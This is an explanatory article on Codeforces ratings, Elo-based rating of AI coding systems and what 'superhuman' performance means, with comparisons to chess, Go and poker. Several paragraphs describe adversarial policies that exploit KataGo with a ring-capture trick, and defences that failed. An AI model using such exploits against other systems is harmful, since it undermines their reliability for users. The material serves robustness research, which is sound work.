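# Top programming contest ratings as evidence of superhuman coding

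## How does a programming contest rating work?

Competitive programming is a sport in which contestants write short programs to solve algorithmic problems under a time limit, usually over the internet. Its main venue is Codeforces, a website created by Mike Mirzayanov and fellow programmers at Saratov State University in Russia. The first Codeforces round, in February 2010, had 175 participants. The site has since run more than a thousand rounds, and each now often draws over ten thousand people. After each rated round, Codeforces recalculates each participant's rating, a number that estimates a contestant's strength from past results, much like a chess rating.

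AI developers now use the same scale. They have a model attempt Codeforces problems, work out what rating a human with those results would hold, and publish it. Some of these ratings are higher than those of nearly every person on the site, and people often cite them as evidence that AI now writes code at a superhuman level. How far they support that claim depends on the contests used and on how a finishing place is converted into a rating.

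### What happens in a round

The default rules that MikeMirzayanov posted in the site's early years give contestants two hours for five problems that they first see when the round starts. Mindeveloped (2026), in *Codeforces Round 1086 (Div. 2)*, announced this format for a round in March 2026. Other organisers vary it. Intellegent, who organised a larger round on 23 May 2026, set nine problems over three hours, worth from 500 points for the easiest to 5,000 for the hardest.

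Each problem describes an input, such as a list of numbers or a map of roads, and the output that a program must compute from it. It also sets limits on running time and memory. The contestant submits the source code of a complete program, which the site's servers compile and run on a series of hidden tests. To pass a test, the program must print a correct answer within the limits. A solution must pass every test, and the clarity and style of its code don't affect the result.

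During a standard round, the servers run only some of the tests, called "pretests". The full set runs after the round ends, so a contestant can finish in the lead and then have a solution rejected. A contestant who has passed the pretests on a problem can also lock it, which gives up the right to resubmit, and then read the solutions of the few dozen others in the same virtual room. Submitting a test that breaks one of those solutions (a "hack") earns 100 points, and a failed attempt loses 50.

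Speed counts as well as correctness. According to a guide to the scoring by the user djm03178, a contestant who solves a problem worth x points in minute t of a round lasting d minutes, after w wrong attempts, receives

max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

points, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. In a two-hour round, a 1,000-point problem loses 4 points a minute. A contestant who solves it in minute 30 after one wrong attempt gets 1,000 − 120 − 50 = 830 points. However late the solution comes and however many attempts it took, it still earns 30% of the starting value.

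Educational rounds and rounds for the weaker divisions use a simpler scheme from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams. Contestants rank by the number of problems they solve, and ties go to the one with the lower total penalty. Each solved problem adds a penalty equal to the minute in which it was solved, plus ten for each earlier wrong attempt. These rounds have no rooms, but for twelve hours afterward anyone may try to find an input that makes an accepted solution fail.

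Both schemes rank the contestants, and the rating uses only that ranking, so finishing one point ahead of someone counts as much as finishing a thousand points ahead.

Codeforces sorts contestants into divisions by rating. Division 1 is for those rated 1900 and above, Division 2 for those below 2100, Division 3 for those below 1600 and Division 4 for those below 1400. Contestants in the overlap between Divisions 1 and 2 can take rated part in either. Contestants rated too high for a round may still enter it without affecting their ratings. For example, shorya1835 (2025), in *Codeforces Round 1049 (Div. 2)*, invited people rated 2100 or more to take part "out of competition". Some rounds combine Divisions 1 and 2 and are rated for everyone. In others, the two divisions work on separate sets of problems at the same time. In the round that chromate00 organised on 23 February 2026, each division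 had seven problems and two and a half hours.

Contestants may consult books, their own notes and code they wrote beforehand. A later rule from MikeMirzayanov restricts the use of language models to solve problems during rated rounds, including by those who enter out of competition. Contestants may still use AI to translate a problem statement, as long as it does not interpret or summarise the text.

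### The Elo model

The Codeforces rating descends from the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The Elo model assumes that the chance of one contestant beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings, through a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and A's chance of winning is one half. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.1) = 10/11. A lead of 200 gives about 76%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 gives a chance of 100/101.

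The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, and a contestant rated 3000 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1500. A rating has meaning only within a rating pool, the set of contestants whose ratings are linked because they have competed with one another, directly or through other contestants.

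In chess, the model covers one game between two players. A Codeforces round produces a single ranking of thousands of contestants, so Mirzayanov had to extend the model. He treated the ranking as a set of games, one for each pair of contestants, with the higher-placed contestant as the winner.

### From a finishing place to a new rating

MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System [updated on October 2015]*, published the formulas and the code. He warned that the site would probably adjust the formulas slightly from time to time, so the steps below describe the 2015 version.

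The calculation starts with the seed, which is the rank a contestant should expect given the ratings of everyone in the contest. The seed is 1, the top rank, plus the sum of the probabilities that each of the others beats this contestant. In Mirzayanov's example, a Division 1 round in 2015, tourist (Gennady Korotkevich) entered with a rating of 3503 and had a seed of about 1.7, while Petr (Petr Mitrichev), rated 3029, had a seed of about 10.7. By the Elo formula, Petr had only about a 6% chance of beating tourist, which adds 0.06 to tourist's seed. The rest of the 0.7 comes from the small chances of all the other contestants.

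After the contest, the site takes the geometric mean of each contestant's seed and actual rank, which is the square root of their product. Someone with a seed of 100 who finishes 25th gets a mean rank of 50, whereas an ordinary average would give 62.5. The geometric mean is always closer to the better of the two places.

The site then finds the rating R at which the contestant's seed, or expected rank, would have equalled this mean rank. There is no simple formula for R, so the program uses binary search. It tries a rating, computes the seed for a contestant with that rating, and repeatedly halves the interval containing R. The contestant's rating then moves halfway from its old value to R.

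A tiny contest shows all of this at work. Suppose four people enter, each rated 1500. Everyone has an even chance against each of the three others, so every seed is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The winner's mean rank is √(2.5 × 1), or about 1.58. For a contestant to have a seed of 1.58 in this field, each of the others must have a 19.4% chance of winning the duel, and the Elo formula turns that into a lead of 248 points. So R is about 1748, and half the distance is a gain of 124 points. The same steps for the others, and the correction that follows, give these figures:

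| Place | Mean rank | R | Change before corrections | Change after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1748 | +124 | +112 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1562 | +31 | +19 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 1444 | −28 | −40 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 1335 | −82 | −94 |

Before corrections, the four changes add up to about +45 points, because the geometric mean of two places is closer to the better one. Without those corrections, ratings would rise round after round even if nobody improved.

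Mirzayanov's first correction removes the surplus by subtracting the average rating change, plus one more point, from each contestant's change. The changes then add up to slightly less than zero. In the example, this correction takes about 12 points from each contestant and leaves the winner with a gain of 112.

The second correction reduces gains among the highest-rated contestants, where Mirzayanov saw a danger that "the rich get richer". The site takes a group of contestants who had the highest ratings before the round and checks whether the group gained points overall. If it did, the site lowers every contestant's rating change by the group's average gain, up to a maximum of about 10 points. Otherwise, it changes nothing, as in the four-person contest, where all four are in the top group and the sum of their changes is already negative.

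Mirzayanov also lists two conditions that a consistent rating should meet, and the site checks both at every recalculation. If contestant A had a lower rating than contestant B before the contest and also finished below B, A can't have the higher rating afterward. If A had the lower rating but finished ahead of B, A's rating change must be at least as large as B's.

In *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System*, rng_58 (2017) estimated from the formula that about 25% of a new rating comes from the latest contest and 75% from all the earlier ones. The formula averages the contestant's seed, or expected rank, with their actual rank, which halves the latest contest's weight. It then moves the rating only halfway to the value that this average implies, which halves the weight again. rng_58 thought the system still changed ratings too much and wanted smaller changes, at least downwards. If the estimate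 is right, a contest's weight shrinks by a quarter each time the contestant enters another one, and the last eight contests carry about 90% of the total, so an established Codeforces rating reflects recent form more than a career average.

*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021), which proposes a rival system called Elo-MMR, points out that Codeforces and TopCoder, an older contest site, built their own rating systems without academic publication or a Bayesian justification, meaning a derivation from explicit probabilities about each contestant's strength. Both systems kept the simplicity of Elo. The choice of formula affects the ratings. Applied to the same Codeforces history in May 2021, Elo-MMR rated only eight active players at 3000 or above, while the top eight on the site's own scale had 3382 or more.

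### Performance ratings

A rating sums up many contests. For a single contest, contestants use a performance rating, which is the rating at which their result would have been expected. The calculation resembles the search for R, but it uses only the actual rank, not the old rating. In the four-person contest, a contestant would be expected to finish second if each of the others had a one-in-three chance of beating them. That corresponds to a lead of 120 points and a performance rating of 1620.

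The example is also a check on rng_58's estimate. The runner-up performed 120 points above their old rating and gained 31 before corrections, about 26% of the difference. The third-placed contestant performed 120 points below their old rating and lost 28, about 23%.

The calculation breaks down for any entrant that nobody beats. A seed of exactly 1 would require that the other entrants had no chance of beating it, and no finite rating achieves that.

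Claims about ratings can be misread if a rating is confused with performance in a single contest. A contestant rated 2400 may well perform at 2900 in one contest when the problems suit them, and their rating will then rise by about 125 points, not 500.

### Titles and the top of the table

Codeforces assigns titles and colours to ranges of ratings. It has changed the boundaries. The title of legendary grandmaster required 2900 points when Codeforces introduced it in 2015, and it now requires 3000.

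| Title | Lowest rating that earns it |
|---|---|
| The holder's own username | 4000 |
| Legendary grandmaster | 3000 |
| International grandmaster | 2600 |
| Grandmaster | 2400 |
| International master | 2300 |
| Master | 2100 |
| Candidate master | 1900 |
| Expert | 1600 |
| Specialist | 1400 |
| Pupil | 1200 |
| Newbie | no minimum |

The top row exists because the contestant tourist reached a rating of 4000 in August 2024. MikeMirzayanov called it a first in the history of competitive programming, immediately named the new rank "Tourist", and asked users to suggest a more neutral name. The Chinese contestant jiangly (Lingyu Jiang) later passed 4000 too, and held the title "jiangly" while his rating stayed above it.

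By 26 May 2026, nobody on the list was rated above 4000. The table shows the Codeforces top ten on that day. The last column gives the chance, under the Elo formula, that the leader finishes ahead of each of the other nine in a contest they both enter.

| Contestant | Rating | Chance that Benq finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Benq | 3792 | – |
| VivaciousAubergine | 3647 | 70% |
| jiangly | 3631 | 72% |
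| Kevin114514 | 3574 | 78% |
| maroonrk | 3521 | 83% |
| strapple | 3515 | 83% |
| Radewoosh | 3461 | 87% |
| tourist | 3428 | 89% |
| turmax | 3378 | 92% |
| Um_nik | 3376 | 92% |

So the second-best human on this list should beat the best about three times in ten. The finishing order in a single round differs a good deal from the rating order. In the Division 1 round of 23 February 2026, chromate00 listed tourist first, followed by ecnerwala, ksun48, jiangly and potato167, and three of those five are missing from the May top ten.

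The list also depends on how quickly the site removes cheaters. In early May 2026, one user counted 3,462 cases across recent rounds in which accounts flagged for cheating still kept their rating gains, 36 days after the first of those rounds (jerrywang0916, 2026, *When will the ratings of problems and cheaters be calculated?*). Removing a cheater from the standings moves honest contestants up, so ratings from such a period are provisional for everyone who took part.

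### What a percentile counts

Announcements about AI often give a rating as a percentile, such as "better than 99.9% of contestants", which most people find easier to grasp than "3000". A percentile depends on the population used to calculate it, and Codeforces has several plausible ones.

The most careful published distribution, *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles* (123gjweq2, March 2024), covers the 89,352 users who had competed within the past six months and had entered at least six contests in all. Their median rating was 1143 and their mean 1205, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 378, and 55% of them held the lowest title. A rating of 1900 was at the 94th percentile, 2400 at the 99.2nd and 3000 at the 99.93rd, with about 60 people rated 3000 or higher.

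Those same 60 or so people look different against other populations. Codeforces had about 1.7 million registered accounts in 2024, many of them long abandoned and some of them bots that forward solutions from other websites. At the other extreme, only about 5,400 of the active users had the 1900 points that admit a contestant to Division 1. Working from the 2024 counts gives roughly these percentiles:

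| Rating | Among active users | Among all accounts | Among active users eligible for Division 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 94th | 99.7th | bottom of the group |
| 2400 | 99.2nd | 99.96th | 87th |
| 3000 | 99.93rd | 99.996th | 99th |

The middle column slightly overstates a contestant's standing because it leaves out strong contestants who have stopped competing. A grandmaster rated 2400 ranks above all but about one in 2,400 accounts, but below about one in eight of the people who qualify for the hardest rounds. A percentile therefore means little unless its population is stated. For comparing an entrant with the best humans, the number of people ranked above it is more informative than any percentage.

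New accounts distort the lower half of the scale. Their displayed rating starts at 0 and rises over the first several contests almost regardless of the results. For example, one Codeforces account placed 12,448th in its first contest, in October 2025, and gained 397 points. It gained another 254, 198, 81, 26 and 35 points in the next five contests, solving one or two problems in each, then lost 15 in the seventh, which left it at 976. Its rating of 397 after one contest mostly reflected how new the account was, which is a good reason for 123gjweq2's minimum of six contests.

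The mean is 1030 instead of 1205 in another count, which drops that minimum and covers the 70,932 users who had entered at least one rated contest within a month. The two counts come from different dates, which may explain part of the gap, but newcomers' low starting ratings must also lower the second mean. A system rated 1200 would be slightly below the first mean and well above the second.

### Ratings as estimates

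A rating is an estimate, since the same person would have placed differently in the same contests on other days. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If a contestant is rated 2700 with an interval from 2500 to 2900, their true level could be grandmaster or high in the international grandmaster range. Codeforces publishes only the rating, without an interval.

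## What does "superhuman" mean in a contest?

People use "superhuman" for several different claims, so they could disagree about whether an AI system was superhuman even if Codeforces published an exact rating for it. The table lists five of these claims and the evidence each would need.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Better than 99% or 99.9% of contestants | A rating, and a stated population to compare it with |
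| Better on average than the best individual | Many contests against that person, on the same problems and under the same rules |
| Better than the best team | Contests against strong teams, since individual ratings don't show how well people work together |
| Better than the best human on every kind of problem | Separate results for each kind, compared with the best human at that kind |
| Unbeatable by any human | A mathematical limit on how badly it can lose or, failing that, a long and unsuccessful search for its weaknesses |

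The percentile claim is the easiest to meet, since even at the 99.93rd percentile of active Codeforces users in 2024, about 60 people ranked higher.

An entrant can be better on average than every other contestant and still lose often. By the Elo formula, an AI rated 100 points above Benq, the top contestant in May 2026, would finish ahead of Benq in only 64% of their contests. Winning a whole round is harder because it means beating everyone at once. Benq's seed, or expected rank, would be about 2.6 in a round against only the other nine contestants in the May top ten.

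A team can do better than any of its members. Suppose three contestants each solve seven of nine problems but miss different ones. Working together, they might solve all nine. In that case, an AI that solved eight would beat each of them but lose to the team.

A contest result can also hide uneven ability, because it adds up the points from every problem. An entrant that solved everything except geometry problems could win many rounds, even though thousands of people would beat it at geometry.

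### Published definitions

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems against adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of the group, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans".

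Like any percentile, these levels depend on the comparison group. In 2024 the Exceptional level started a little below 2400 among all active Codeforces users, but at about 3000 among those eligible for Division 1. The Superhuman level does not have this problem, because a system that outperforms everyone also outperforms every subgroup. But its definition does not specify whether the system must win on average or every time. Among systems built for one task, Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaGo (Go) at the Exceptional level, and the later game programs AlphaZero and Stockfish at the Superhuman level. They call these placements approximate. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each lost a game in their most famous matches, which may be why they rank lower.

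An AI could be superhuman at contest programming and still fall far short of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks of human interest, which rules out AlphaGo because it plays only Go.

Some definitions require an AI to match or beat people across a range of tasks. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses game theory to define a superhuman general AI. Such an AI must outperform a representative human player in at least one game and do at least as well as that player in all the others. Human experts must also judge its strategy to be no worse than average in every game. In programming, an AI that met this definition would have no type of problem at which it was weak.

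*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets a statistical test for superintelligence, with groups of human experts as opponents. It sorts tasks into families and computes a margin for each:

m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

Here q_A and q_H are the average scores of the AI and the expert group, n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation across tasks of the difference between their scores. A typical threshold is a margin of 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. Superintelligence requires passing in every family and meeting conditions on self-improvement and other abilities.

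Suppose an AI beats a team of experts by an average of 20 percentage points on 25 geometry problems, and the difference has a standard deviation of 50 points. Then s/√n is 10 points and the margin is 20/10 = 2, just enough to pass. With the same standard deviation, a lead of only 2 points on 2,500 problems would also pass. The test can show that a lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the lead has to be reported separately.

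Whoever claims that a system is superhuman often also chooses the tasks it is tested on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set. If a developer picks the contests on which it reports a rating, the rating may not show how the system would do on others, even if every result is correct.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes replacing comparisons with human performance with a measure of how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, including useful ones that no human can do. A contest rating can't measure this because it reflects how well the finished system performs, without accounting for the time and computing power used to train it.

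### Standards for human baselines

A claim that a system is superhuman needs a human baseline, a measurement of how well people do on the same tasks. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the baselines behind such claims in language understanding. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests, the best systems outscored humans on six. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the human baseline had dropped to 30th place.

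The human scores came mostly from paid online workers, who earned as little as $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE test. On six of the ten tests, people answered only 100 questions each, in one case 3% of the total, while the systems answered all of them. Some of the official answers were wrong. For one question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key listed "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A system can learn accidental patterns in the answers during training, but a person who reasons correctly loses the mark.

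Declerck and colleagues contrasted these baselines with chess, where Deep Blue had to play the world champion. They found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but added that, because of the same flaws, no one could claim that humans were still better. They recommended training and paying human participants properly, describing who they were, and publishing their individual answers.

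The problem extends beyond language tests. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small or conveniently chosen samples, different test questions for humans and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use, along with any differences between the human and AI tests.

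Researchers disagree about which humans to compare AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. That makes sense for general abilities, but most such adults can't program, so beating them at Codeforces problems would show very little.

Romero and colleagues want to measure difficulty against the whole world population. They give a task the difficulty level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who would succeed at it and B is a base estimated from test data. If B is 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do has level 2, and a problem that only 60 of the world's 8 billion people could solve has a level of about 8.1. If nobody could solve a problem, p would be zero and the level infinite, so the scale can't measure how far an AI is beyond the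 best human.

Codeforces avoids many of the faults in the language tests. Thousands of people attempt the same problems, they care about the result, and the site publishes every contestant's score. But the contestants are volunteers, and the best in the world may skip a given round. For a fair comparison, the AI must also have the same time limits, tools and number of attempts as the contestants.

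### Chess and Go

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, with each draw worth half a point.

That score is weak evidence that the machine was the better player. If it were only as good as Kasparov and half their games were draws, it would still win a six-game match about 39% of the time and tie about 23% of the time.

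In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat asked whether the match had shown the machine to be better than the best humans, and answered "No, at least not yet". They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but wasted his chances. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. In the sixth, he made a well-known opening blunder on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves. They also noted that Deep Blue had yet to beat the other top grandmasters, and that Anatoly Karpov's style, for example, might give it trouble.

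There were few other games by which to judge Deep Blue. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine at IBM, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that a smaller version played two short matches against grandmasters before the 1997 match and won both by 1.5 to 0.5.

Kasparov also had little chance to study his opponent. In 1996, he lost the first game of a match against an earlier version of Deep Blue, found weaknesses in its play, and won three of the next five games to take the match 4–2. IBM then prepared the new version in secret. After losing to it, Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch and the records of ten of its games in advance.

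In 2002 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, a program running on commercially available hardware. Programs won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, when Kramnik lost. That was the last major match between a human and a computer. Kasparov's defeat was therefore an early sign of superhuman chess, but it took nearly another decade of matches to remove the doubt.

Go followed a similar course, but much faster. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had about a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning a game runs from 28% to over 99%.

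A later version, known as Master, won 60 straight online games against professionals between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017. If the games were independent, the 95% interval for its chance of winning a game has a lower bound of 94%, which corresponds to a lead of about 480 Elo points. This estimate averages over many opponents, so the lead over the best of them could be smaller. In May 2017, Master played three formal games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and won all three.

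### How a poker match reduced luck

Poker is harder to test because a weaker player with better cards can win for a long time. In January 2017, a program called Libratus played four top specialists in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which a player may bet all their chips at any time. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus defeated them over 120,000 hands.

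The organisers used duplicate deals to cancel much of the luck, pairing the professionals and dealing each set of cards twice. If Libratus held two aces against one member of a pair, the other member held the same aces against Libratus in another room. If Libratus won $5,000 with the aces and lost $4,600 against them, its net win of $400 would be a better measure of how well each side played than either result alone, because each side had the aces once. Some luck remains, because the betting may differ between the two tables and a hand may end early at one of them.

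The large number of hands removed much of the remaining luck. Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is $14.72 a hand, or about 147 thousandths of the $100 "big blind", the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. The result had a statistical significance of 99.98%, which implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 40 thousandths. After one day of the 20-day match, or about 6,000 hands, the standard error would have been about 180 thousandths, more than the average lead per hand.

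Libratus also finished ahead of each of the four professionals. The match is therefore much stronger evidence than the six games in New York. It is good evidence that Libratus was better on average than leading specialists, but it doesn't show that nobody could beat Libratus.

### Average and worst-case superiority

The Elo model rates all players on a single scale, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. In practice, a player may have a weakness that most opponents never find, and an opponent who does find it can win without being strong in general.

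*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict its moves, but could not see the network's internal values. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

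The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best humans. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

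Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating can describe its results. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it more than 600 Elo points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human, but its losses to amateurs would put it below them.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used the same attack against several other top programs. These programs are better at Go than any human on average, but a human who knows the attack can beat them consistently.

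In a follow-up, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developers had already added such positions to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but further training raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries. A new one, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games.
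- **A different type of neural network.** The researchers trained a professional-level program with a new design, and it fell to the same kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would not. KataGo fails this test even though it is far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

Other games show the same gap between average and worst-case strength. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game used in AI research. Two programs that were closely matched against each other had win rates 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Even the average comparison required many games, since 1,000 still left an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points in the win rate.

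Showing that a program is unbeatable takes mathematics or a search of every possible line of play. Researchers at the University of Alberta came close in 2015 with Cepheus, a program for a simpler form of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that a perfect opponent who knew its whole strategy could win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. No one has established a comparable limit for programs that play full-scale Go.

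Rivals in a programming contest have few ways to attack one another, apart from hacking a faulty solution. A problem-setter has many more, and could look for types of problem that a particular AI system gets wrong. Ordinary rounds are written for humans, so good results in them are evidence of how well the system performs on average, but little evidence of how it would do against a problem-setter trying to defeat it.

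## How do AI systems get a contest rating?

People earn a Codeforces rating by entering rated rounds, but the site's rules bar AI systems from solving problems in them. Developers therefore rely on simulated contests, in which a model attempts the problems from a past round. Some developers estimate the rating from where the model would have placed in the original standings, while others use the number and difficulty of the problems it solved.

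### Placing a model in past standings

The developers score the model's submissions under the rules of the round and see where that score would have placed it among the human contestants. They then find the performance rating for that place. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, use the equation

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Here m is the model's rank, r_i is the rating of human contestant i, and r is the model's unknown rating. Each term is the chance that contestant i finishes ahead of a model rated r. Quan and colleagues solve the equation separately for each contest and average the results, instead of updating a running rating as Codeforces does.

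The printed CodeElo equation leaves out the 1 that Codeforces adds to this sum to get the seed, so the two formulas give different ratings near the top of the standings. Suppose an AI competed against the ten highest-rated humans of May 2026. If it finished second, its performance rating would be about 3950 by the Codeforces formula and about 3800 by the printed equation. If it finished first, the Codeforces formula would give no finite rating, while the printed equation would give about 3950. The difference is negligible for a model that places 500th.

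*Solvita* (2026), which describes a system that runs a language model in a problem-solving loop, also inserts the system's results into human standings. It calls the resulting rating an estimate for particular contests and does not claim that it equals an official account rating.

### Fitting a rating to problem difficulty

After a round, Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating on the same scale as the contestants. Someone rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000 during the contest. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, use this to treat each problem as an opponent. The chance that a model rated r solves a problem of difficulty d_i is

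p_i(r) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d_i − r)/400))

Let y_i be 1 if the model solved problem i and 0 if it failed. The likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of results for a given r, is then

L(r) = Π p_i(r)^(y_i) × (1 − p_i(r))^(1 − y_i)

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues take the product over all the problems, multiply it by a prior, which is a bell curve of how plausible each rating is before any results come in, and choose the r that maximizes it. Without the prior, a model that solved every problem would have an infinite rating. The sharpness of the peak at the chosen r also gives a standard error.

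Leaving the prior aside, the likelihood is highest at the rating r where the p_i(r) add up to the number of problems the model solved. Suppose a model attempts five problems rated 1600, 2000, 2400, 2800 and 3200 and solves three of them. At a rating of 2600, its chances of solving them are about 100%, 97%, 76%, 24% and 3%, which add up to 3.0, so its estimated rating is about 2600. If it had solved four, the estimate would be about 3000.

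On a fixed set of problems, the rating therefore depends on how many the model solves, not which ones. Solving the three hardest gives the same 2600 as solving the three easiest. Difficulty does affect the rating when the sets of problems differ. For example, OpenAI's model o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that need "two pointers", a simple technique for scanning a list, and 37% of those that need a segment tree, a data structure for answering questions about stretches of a list. Its rating was 1923 on the first group and 2495 on the second, because the segment-tree problems were about 850 points harder on average.

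This method doesn't need contest standings, so it can combine problems from many rounds. It also doesn't factor in the model's speed, but the difficulty ratings come from people working under a time limit. Some people who failed a problem might have solved it with another hour, so a model without a comparable time limit still has an advantage.

### Entering live contests

A live contest avoids most of these reconstructions. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) called it an unbiased test but said it was too complex and unstable for a regular benchmark. The Codeforces rule on AI has since added another obstacle. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the site can't verify compliance and doesn't enforce the rule, so a developer could probably enter unnoticed, but doing so would break the rule.

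The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, has allowed AI entries. In 2024, OpenAI entered its o1-ioi system. Like the students, it had ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions on each. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a test of another system during IOI 2026, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. These contests give a system a score and a place among the students, but not a Codeforces rating.

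### AlphaCode and o3

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in 2022, was the first system to compete at roughly the level of an ordinary contestant. Li and colleagues tested it on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. For each problem, AlphaCode generated a very large number of programs and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted up to ten, starting with one from the largest group.

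Li and colleagues simulated entering AlphaCode in live contests, with 7,500 of Google's AI chips generating programs throughout each one. AlphaCode submitted its programs for each problem in up to three batches, no later than 14, 62 and 110 minutes into the contest. The researchers then applied the Codeforces rating updates contest by contest, as if AlphaCode had held an account. Their version of the formula reproduced human contestants' ratings to within 15 points. AlphaCode's rating averaged 1238 over three evaluations, higher than that of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months.

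By 2025, OpenAI had trained "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rating of 2724 for one of them, o3, which OpenAI expected would place it among the top 200 active contestants. The test used 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024 that were open to Division 1 contestants. For each problem, OpenAI generated 1,162 programs with o3, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to ten of the highest-ranked.

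To rate o3, OpenAI worked out its rank in each contest and chose the rating that made those ranks most likely, given the ratings of the human contestants. It gave each contest equal weight, however many people took part. The company checked that the method recovered the known ratings of humans from their results.

OpenAI also published the results for each problem, and a count of those results shows that o3 solved 73 of 102, or about 72%. Among humans who had entered at least eight of the contests, the best solved more than 85% of their problems. o3's results didn't always follow the difficulty ratings. In one March 2024 round, 848 of the 1,162 programs solved a problem rated 2400, but only one solved an easier problem rated 2000, and o3 didn't submit that program.

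### CodeElo and LiveCodeBench Pro

A developer that tests its own model can choose conditions that favor the model. CodeElo and LiveCodeBench Pro instead apply the same conditions to models from many companies.

Quan and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested models on 387 problems from 54 Codeforces contests held from May to November 2024. They left out contests solely for Division 1 because most models struggled with even the easiest problems there. They used a program to submit each solution to Codeforces. Home-made tests can miss mistakes that the site's hidden tests catch, and they can misjudge problems with several correct answers, which the site's judging programs can handle. Such problems made up 30 of the 100 that the team sampled.

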